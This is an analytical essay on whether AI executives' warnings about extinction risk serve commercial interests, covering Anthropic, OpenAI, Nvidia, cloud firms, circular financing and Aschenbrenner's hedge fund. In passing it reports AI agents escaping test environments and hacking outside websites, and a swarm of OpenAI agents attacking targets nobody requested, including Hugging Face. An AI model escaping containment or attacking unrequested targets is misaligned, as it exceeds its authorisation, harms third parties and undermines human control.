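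Anthropic's claim about accelerated research is easier to test, since "imminently" implies months rather than decades. But Anthropic itself defined the threshold, and it has a commercial reason to say it has reached it.

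## The charge that warnings about AI are marketing

Anthropic gave investors a milder warning about extinction than Amodei gives the public. Many critics think the public warnings are a form of advertising. They accuse AI companies of talking about danger to convince investors that their products are powerful, to attract press coverage and recruits, to bring in rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, or to draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A company could be guilty of one of these without being guilty of the others.

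### Worries older than the companies

Some critics go further and treat extinction risk as a story companies made up. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that this is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In his 2011 interview, Legg said the risk of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

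The belief that AI is dangerous is too old to have been invented as marketing, but it can still become convenient. Krueger, who has built his own career partly on AI safety, conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote a product.

The best-known current estimates of p(doom) among the leaders are Amodei's 10–25% and Musk's 10–20%. Hassabis declines to give a number but has called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Altman, who has needed investors more than Hassabis has, usually describes the danger without a percentage. If a high p(doom) were mainly a way to raise money, he would have had good reason to publish one.

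### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. Some researchers accused OpenAI of courting publicity. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

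The warning about GPT-2 brought OpenAI far more press coverage than research of this kind usually received. OpenAI was also becoming a business. It set up a for-profit arm in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But Microsoft was paying for much larger future systems, and could have judged GPT-2's abilities without the warning. Delaying the release cost OpenAI little money because it had no product to sell, though the delay annoyed researchers who could not test the company's claims.

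GPT-2 did not cause the harm OpenAI feared, but later models contributed to it. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its systems, although the campaigns reached few people. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of misuse but was wrong about how soon it would matter.

### The extinction statement of 2023

In March 2023 Musk founded xAI and, with other technology executives, signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful models. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that none of these executives paused.

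Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Hundreds of academics also signed, including Yoshua Bengio, who was one of the most cited researchers in the field and did not run an AI company.

The statement helped bring the companies' concerns to governments. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its wording that September. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the question reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and the European Union added duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act. These obligations cost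 the companies little compared with what they were spending on training.

Nobody can yet say whether the statement was right about extinction, but one objection to it has weakened. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in Undark, a science magazine, that there was no obvious path from the models of 2023 to an AI that could form hostile intentions or escape all containment. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that AI agents have since escaped from companies' test environments and hacked outside websites. Escaping one badly designed test is very different from defeating every human effort at control, but it is a step in that direction.

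### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gained publicity and closer ties with companies that wanted to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, but it gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. How much it gave up is unclear, since a company short of computing power might have had to ration an expensive model anyway.

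This danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no shares in Anthropic, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In July, Anthropic published an attack that the model had found on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers, who had an interest in defending it, withdrew it the next day.

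A warning can therefore be both good marketing and true. A company that warns "Our model can break into computer networks" is also telling customers that the model is powerful, and outsiders can test the claim. The warning "AI might kill everyone" gives much less information about any particular product, and outsiders can't test it in the same way.

### The calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticised "doomerism" and the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024. Quartz thought the essay read like "a positioning statement". Eight months later, Amodei was calling for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He thinks a pause in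 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He immediately committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed his general direction within nine hours. The idea already had support among staff. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a July letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

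On 30 November the leaders went further, with proposals collected in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei suggested a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The law would also let the government block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

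Of the two detailed proposals, OpenAI's was vaguer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They proposed to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also promoted the product they were warning about, writing that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

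The companies had plenty to gain. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic was also about to sell shares. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make the most advanced AI illegal.

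OpenAI and Anthropic also made some sacrifices. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Altman postponed its flotation. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and pushed back releases. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a tenth of a year.

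David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, had proposed a test of the leaders' sincerity on the night of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was "an election-season psyop" or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Few critics commit themselves to a test in advance. But Sacks did not say how long a slowdown would have to last, so he and the companies can disagree about whether they passed. Most of what outsiders know about the delays comes from the companies, which is a good reason to want the embedded evaluators.

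It is too early to judge Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet, because the period he gave runs from March to September 2027.

### Danger as a pitch to investors

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, describes several incentives to promote fear of AI in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. One is that investors may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Calo makes a similar point: "Doomsaying is great marketing." If they are right, we would expect companies to warn most loudly when they are raising money, and to give investors the strongest warnings.

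The record mostly contradicts this charge. Altman sounded less alarmed as OpenAI's need for capital grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in *The Intelligence Age*, published weeks before a funding round, was disruption to jobs. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about AI's benefits, the month before Amazon's second investment. The mild wording of Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence against the charge. Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the charge better, since Anthropic issued its loudest warnings within weeks of its flotation, but OpenAI postponed its own flotation at the same time.

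Most heads of large technology companies have also dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has accused people who warn about AI of having ulterior motives, compared AI to a microwave oven. All four companies stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI, so if talk of extinction reliably created that enthusiasm, it would be strange for their leaders to dismiss the danger.

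This is only moderate evidence, because a start-up may benefit from a frightening reputation that would hurt an established company with many other products. The dismissals also served the interests of the people who made them, because large companies have customers to reassure and regulators to keep away.

There is little direct evidence about whether warnings affect valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, and the company announced Mythos Preview between those dates. But its sales were growing very quickly, and investors could have valued the model's abilities without caring about the warning. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so researchers can now study how the price moves after each warning. The effect of the first large warning will be hard to isolate, because on 30 November Amodei's rivals issued similar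 appeals and Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption standards.

Showing that a model is capable plausibly helps a company commercially, and Mythos Preview probably helped Anthropic with investors. There is much less support for the claim that talking about extinction helps commercially.

### Press coverage, recruits and customers

The charge that warnings attract attention is much stronger, partly because Amodei has confirmed some of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, so that rivals will copy the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Amodei presents this as a way to improve the industry, and it may be one, but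 it also means that a reputation for caution has commercial value.

Ng describes how this value could affect someone who never intends to deceive. A person makes a mild statement about AI's dangers, receives praise and attention, and becomes more alarmist over time. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This would be motivated reasoning rather than strategic distortion, and it could just as easily happen to a sceptic whose audience likes to hear that AI is overrated. Ng warns that any one person's motives are hard to guess.

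Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes books about technology and attention, thinks the AI companies' conduct proves bad faith. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls their warnings "doom trolling" and argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders.

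The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that a company believes the warning and also believes that rivals will build the technology if it stops. Krueger told the Canadian parliament that this is roughly how the executives think. He said they are scared of what they are a few years from building and want someone to halt the race, but assume that nobody can. He thinks this assumption is a serious mistake, and that some of them simply want to make a lot of money. Newport may be right that carrying on is immoral, but executives who carry on may still sincerely believe in the danger.

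Such publicity may help Anthropic while hurting the industry, because a reputation for safety distinguishes the company from its competitors even if its warnings make people trust all AI less. The political damage has been large. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers saw AI leaders as a liability. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi also cites a poll in which a majority of Americans thought AI was bad for society. The warnings cannot be the only cause, since people also object to data centres and fear for their jobs.

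Fear of extinction may not be the best way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Some of the team work for organisations that try to shape public opinion or policy on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work.

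### Rules that burden rivals

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would put smaller developers out of business. He is right that such costs weigh more on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that makes $40 million a year, but only about 0.1% of what Anthropic took in during a single quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion.

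Whether regulation leads to capture depends on who has to comply. Companies aiming for capture should seek rules that cover small developers and resist rules that bind only themselves. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders argued against covering small developers. The Decoder quotes Altman, Brockman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever urging governments not to apply "similar standards to technology far below this bar". Amodei's proposals also concern companies at the frontier, but they would still burden a new company trying to reach it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, may want to invest in such a company.

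The companies' record on binding rules is worse. Altman warned in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that mainly covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Small rivals were largely exempt, so a company seeking to burden them had little to gain from the bill. The companies' behavior looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation, combined with support for it in general terms.

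Anthropic's record is mixed. Its draft federal bill would have overridden some state laws, a step Curi notes the company had broadly opposed, and an Anthropic official later retreated from parts of the bill. Amodei wants America to keep its controls on chip exports to China. He cites security reasons, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

If the companies were trying to capture the American government, they had not succeeded by December 2026. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, only a voluntary agreement at the White House. It is still reasonable to suspect capture in particular clauses, and that suspicion can be tested by checking who is exempt, who pays and which existing laws would disappear.

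### Attention to present harms

Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while he argues that AI executives talk about future threats to make present ones look small. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press, pointing out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

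*AGI Hype* explains why companies might benefit from distracting lawmakers with AGI. If lawmakers concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, companies can profit from ordinary AI under loose rules. If AGI does arrive, today's business plans may be worthless anyway, so the companies lose little by having asked for rules about it. This argument assumes that attention to the dangers of AGI reduces attention to those of ordinary AI.

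*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that assumption in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

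The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that alarming headlines make the public forget present harms. But they measured opinions after people read a few headlines, and the critics are mostly concerned with what legislators and journalists do over several years, including how parliaments use their limited time.

Policymakers still addressed present harms after the extinction statement. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction would divert resources, called the order "quite comprehensive". Her organisation received a $1.33 million grant from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, its largest from Ford until then. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House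 of Lords said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the AI Act, which he says von der Leyen tried to weaken after she began to speak of AI as an extinction risk. But the version that became law in 2024 kept its restrictions on uses such as hiring and policing. The Commission proposed delaying and softening parts of it in November 2025, more than two years after her speech, and justified this mainly as a way to cut costs for European businesses.

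The critics have a better example in news coverage. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) describes a week in September when reporters revealed details of AI companies' military contracts and of Anthropic's monitoring of activists. Coverage soon shifted to a mathematical breakthrough and Coxon's resignation over the danger of superintelligence. The companies benefited from the change of subject, though it was not a marketing plan, since Coxon was attacking them.

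## Nvidia and other sellers of computing power

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% in a CBS interview in September 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang said warnings about AI made no sense coming from people who build it, so those people must have "ulterior reasons", though he did not know what those were.

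Huang risks little by forecasting that the world will survive 2030, because nobody would be alive to hold him to account if he were wrong. Survival would not refute the people he is criticising, since most of them think catastrophe is less likely than not and few predict it by 2030.

A few days later Huang dismissed a 10–20% estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) notes in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself calls such numbers a "wild guess". But if the evidence is too thin to support 10%, it can't justify an estimate of zero either.

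Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts the CBS interview with Huang's earlier advice that AI companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang gave that advice on 14 September, not in August, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. That was four days before CBS released its first extract. He may not have changed his mind in between, because he also told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which is compatible with telling a company in trouble to stop. If he did change his mind, new evidence is unlikely to be the reason, given how little time had passed. Huang leaves the decision to slow down to each company, whereas Amodei wants all of them to slow down together.

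### What Huang and Nvidia could lose

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion (93%) of it, so the company now depends almost entirely on the construction of AI infrastructure.

Huang's own fortune also depends on Nvidia. *出轨风波牵动千亿资产？* (王, 2026) values his 871 million shares at about $162.5 billion on 9 November. His family foundation owns about 59 million of these, from which he and his wife gain nothing financially. He has no special voting rights (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*), so unlike Anthropic's founders, he needs other shareholders' support to keep his job. He lost it for less than two weeks in November after reports about his personal conduct.

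On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). A fall of that size would reduce the value of a $162.5 billion holding by about $5.5 billion, more than a quarter of the value of Amodei's stake in Anthropic. Share prices can recover from one bad day, but a law that slowed the training of new models could reduce Nvidia's sales for years.

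In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company's revenue forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. Tighter controls on China would hardly affect that forecast, so Huang now has more to lose from a slowdown in America.

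### Why a chip seller wants high demand and low danger

Customers will buy more chips if they expect AI to be extremely valuable, but governments may restrict its development if they expect it to be extremely dangerous. Nvidia therefore benefits when people believe AI is powerful enough to transform the economy and safe enough to build at full speed.

Nvidia sells chips to large and small laboratories, so it doesn't share the interest a large laboratory might have in licensing rules that keep out small competitors. Huang also has a commercial quarrel with Anthropic, which supports export controls and uses rival chips made by Google and Amazon. Interview notes in *YouTube Research* (2026) quote him as attributing all the growth in those chips to Anthropic. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which gives him a reason to want it to succeed.

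Nvidia can profit from a danger that customers address by buying more equipment, but not from one that requires them to stop buying. Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that there was no better way to create demand "than to create a problem", referring to alarm about AI and cybersecurity. Later that month Nvidia launched a system for controlling AI agents, part of which runs on its own processors. An Nvidia vice president said the system could have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

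Huang's public position closely matches this interest. He calls safety "paramount" and treats it as an engineering problem, but rejects talk of extinction. However, he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" in July, before the share price fell in September, so the fall did not cause his opinion. An engineer with no Nvidia shares could also hold this view.

### Huang's dated forecasts

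| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The world's data centres will be worth $2 trillion, up from $1 trillion | 2028 or 2029 | Not due; on course |
| March 2024 | AGI, if that means beating most people on a set of tests | March 2029 | Came true early |
| March 2025 | Annual spending on data centres reaches $1 trillion | 2028 | Not due; on course |
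| August 2025 | $3–4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure | 2030 | Not due; wording unclear |
| October 2025 | $500 billion in sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025 and 2026 | End of 2026 | Almost certain to come true |
| March 2026 | At least $1 trillion in sales of those chips | End of 2027 | Not due |
| March 2026 | AGI already exists | Immediate | Turns on the definition |

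None of the deadlines has passed, but two of the forecasts can already be judged. The first is Huang's forecast of AGI as measured by tests. His examples included bar exams and logic tests, which AI now handles better than most people. But he set an easy target, since a year before his forecast OpenAI had announced a model that could pass a bar exam.

The $500 billion forecast was harder to meet. Nvidia's total revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. It forecast $78 billion for the next quarter, took in $212 billion in the six months to October, and forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter, which brings the total to about $636 billion. Even if a tenth of that came from outside data centres, the remaining $570 billion or so would exceed the forecast by more than enough to account for sales of older chips.

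The $3–4 trillion forecast will be harder to score because Nvidia has presented it both as spending by the end of the decade and as an annual figure. Spread over five years, it would average $600–800 billion a year, roughly what the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. As an annual figure, it would be about five times that amount.

Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already exists, after Fridman suggested testing for it by whether AI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said it could, but put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The same systems might not qualify as AGI under Hassabis's stricter definition. Huang's claim suits a chip seller because it implies that AI is already extraordinary and has not caused a catastrophe.

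### Cloud companies, SoftBank and the banks

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in the laboratories that rent computers from them. Amazon and Google's combined stake in Anthropic was worth more than $400 billion at the company's flotation price. These holdings can also raise reported profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment.

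The laboratories are also among these companies' largest customers. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that customers had signed up for $625 billion of business they had not yet paid for, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Much of Microsoft's expected demand therefore depends on whether OpenAI can earn or raise enough money to pay.

The cloud companies' forecasts of their own spending have proved too low. In early 2025 Alphabet planned to invest about $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, but Alphabet spent roughly $91 billion and Amazon roughly $131 billion. This is good evidence that their executives believe in the demand, but weaker evidence that the demand will last, because a company can make a spending forecast come true by spending the money. Microsoft cannot by itself fulfil the forecast that its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, made in February 2026. He predicted that AI would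 fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

In February 2025, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said AGI would come much sooner than the two to three years he had recently predicted. The next month, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and in October it sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion to help pay for its AI investments. Son evidently believed in OpenAI, but the investment also gave him a much larger financial stake in his forecast being right.

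Banks earn fees by arranging the loans and share sales that pay for AI. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres by 2028, about half of which would have to come from sources other than the largest technology companies' own cash. Morgan Stanley could earn fees by arranging some of that outside funding, and in the same year it helped arrange more than $27 billion for a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

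However, banks do not always promote the boom. JPMorgan calculated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion of extra revenue every year to earn a 10% return on the planned investment. Banks customarily wait 25 days after a flotation before publishing analysts' reports, so most of the first reports from Anthropic's 22 underwriters should appear in mid-December. Researchers will then have a better test of bias, because they can compare these reports with those from other banks, as Michaely and Womack did for the flotations of the early 1990s.

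### How circular financing inflates demand

In circular financing, a seller gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the seller's products. For example, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in a laboratory. The laboratory spends all of it renting computers from a cloud company, which uses $7 billion to buy Nvidia chips. At Nvidia's current profit margin, the chips cost about $1.8 billion to make. Nvidia has paid out $11.8 billion and received $7 billion, so it has $4.8 billion less cash, but it owns $10 billion of shares and reports $7 billion of revenue. Journalists could add the $10 billion of investment, $10 billion of cloud revenue and $7 billion of chip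 sales to get $27 billion, before anyone outside these three companies has paid for anything.

An analyst who sees the $7 billion order may forecast further growth from it, although Nvidia's own money paid for the order. If the laboratory fails to attract customers, Nvidia loses both future orders and the value of its shares in the laboratory. But if customers pay the laboratory more than the computing costs, the investment only let the laboratory buy the chips earlier. Car makers similarly lend money to their buyers, which is a normal business as long as the buyers can repay it.

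Nvidia's investments in the two leading laboratories are too small to explain most of its sales. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in early 2026 and agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Even if the laboratories used all of that money to order Nvidia chips within a year, the orders would be less than a tenth of the roughly $420 billion in revenue Nvidia expects for its current financial year.

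Smaller cloud companies are harder to assess. Nvidia owns shares in one of them, CoreWeave, and promised in 2025 to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. The part of Nvidia's business that includes sales to such companies grew by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter, much faster than its data-centre business as a whole.

Demand from outside the circle is also substantial. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, about a tenth of the annual revenue JPMorgan thought the whole industry would need. But Anthropic will need much more revenue or new investors to pay for all the computing it has committed to buy. Circular financing is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of future demand than for current sales figures.

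### Forecasts from people who see the orders

Chip makers and cloud companies see orders before anyone else, so their short-term forecasts may be well informed even though the companies have a stake in them. Nvidia publishes forecasts of its own revenue about three months ahead, and these can be checked directly against the revenue it later reports.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's forecast | Actual revenue | Difference |
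|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion | −18% |
| July 2022 | $8.1 billion | $6.7 billion | −17% |
| July 2023 | $11.0 billion | $13.5 billion | +23% |
| July 2024 | $28.0 billion | $30.0 billion | +7% |
| July 2025 | $45.0 billion | $46.7 billion | +4% |
| January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | +5% |

Nvidia beat its forecast in all eleven quarters from July 2023 to January 2026. If its stake biased these forecasts, it biased them downwards, which made them easier to beat. Outside analysts were further off. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 expected the largest cloud companies to increase investment by about 20%, but the actual increase was more than 50% each time. A reader who dismissed Huang's optimism because he owns shares would have forecast less accurately than one who believed him.

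The two misses occurred when demand suddenly weakened, first after a cryptocurrency mining boom and then in the gaming chip market. Orders predict sales poorly at such times because customers can delay or cancel them. During a shortage, customers may also order more than they need in the hope of getting enough, which makes demand look strongest just before it falls.

Nvidia has backed its current forecasts with money. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The chips and other products it sold in that quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. This is a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the stated belief. It makes strategic distortion unlikely, but it also gives Nvidia a new reason to keep its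 customers optimistic, because it will have to pay for supplies even if orders fall.

These comparisons rely on Nvidia's accounts, which the SEC is examining. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, reports that the investigation is at an early stage and may not lead to charges. The article also reports that Nvidia now classifies sales by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which removed Singapore from its published figures. American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). If some of Nvidia's chips did reach China this way, stricter enforcement could reduce demand that currently looks secure.

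Nvidia's orders are less useful for forecasts several years ahead. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that after its latest results the company predicted growth of about 75% in the financial year ending January 2028. That implies revenue of more than $700 billion, and Nvidia may already have orders for part of it. For 2030 it has to rely much more on general reasoning. When an interviewer asked Huang in May 2026 how far ahead he tries to predict demand, he began with who would benefit from automated intelligence and what infrastructure it would need, according to a Milken Institute transcript (2026). Outsiders can reason in the same way without seeing Nvidia's orders. Those orders give Huang no advantage in forecasting the risk of extinction, because demand for chips does not indicate whether people can control the AI that runs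 on them.

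## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and the fund built on it

Leopold Aschenbrenner acquired a financial stake in his AGI forecast at almost the same time as he made it, whereas Jensen Huang owned his Nvidia shares long before he made forecasts about AGI. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner from its safety research team in April 2024. He published a 165-page forecast of AGI that June, and by July he was running a hedge fund that bet on it. Hedge funds invest for wealthy clients and institutions, and can borrow heavily or bet that shares will fall.

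*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) extrapolates from growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Aschenbrenner estimated that both factors had been growing about threefold a year. He expected effective compute to grow roughly 100,000-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027, about as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That earlier growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, so similar growth might take them to the level of an expert.

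Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining it as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also warned that the error bars were large. The growth in computing is measurable, but his comparison of AI models with schoolchildren is a loose analogy, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the date.

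Aschenbrenner also included an investment tip in the essay, telling readers that shares of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were "still not even close to fully priced in".

### Two years of gains and one month of losses

The fund, also called Situational Awareness, started with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). It bought shares in data-centre operators, memory-chip makers and power suppliers. The Free Press reports that it also bet against software companies, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to ruin. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026.

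In July, memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Fortune (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital behind these bets, and that rival traders who had worked out what he owned bet against those holdings, expecting him to have to sell. Suppose an investor puts up $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, to $320, the investor still owes $300 and has only $20 of the original $100 left. The lender will then demand more cash, and an investor who cannot provide it has to sell and gains nothing if the price later recovers.

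On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to his clients that this seemed "like a particularly good time to add funds", according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within a week he had sold most of the fund's public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at a discount.

Aschenbrenner told clients on 24 November that the fund had lost 67% in July and 65% after fees over the third quarter, but was still up 88.5% for the year to September (Dina 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). On these figures, $100 invested on 1 January grew to about $539 by the end of June, then fell to $189 by the end of September. A client who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 left at the end of September and would need a gain of 186% to recover.

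### How large the fund was

Published figures for the fund's size range from $225 million to $45 billion, partly because the fund grew and shrank quickly and partly because the figures measure different things.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $225 million | Money from the first backers |
| October 2025 | More than $1.5 billion | Money under management |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.5 billion | American-listed holdings in a regulatory filing |
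| 31 March 2026 | $13.7 billion | The same |
| Early July 2026 | $45 billion | Assets at their peak |
| 30 July 2026 | About $10 billion | What remained after the sale |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.6 billion | American-listed holdings in a regulatory filing |

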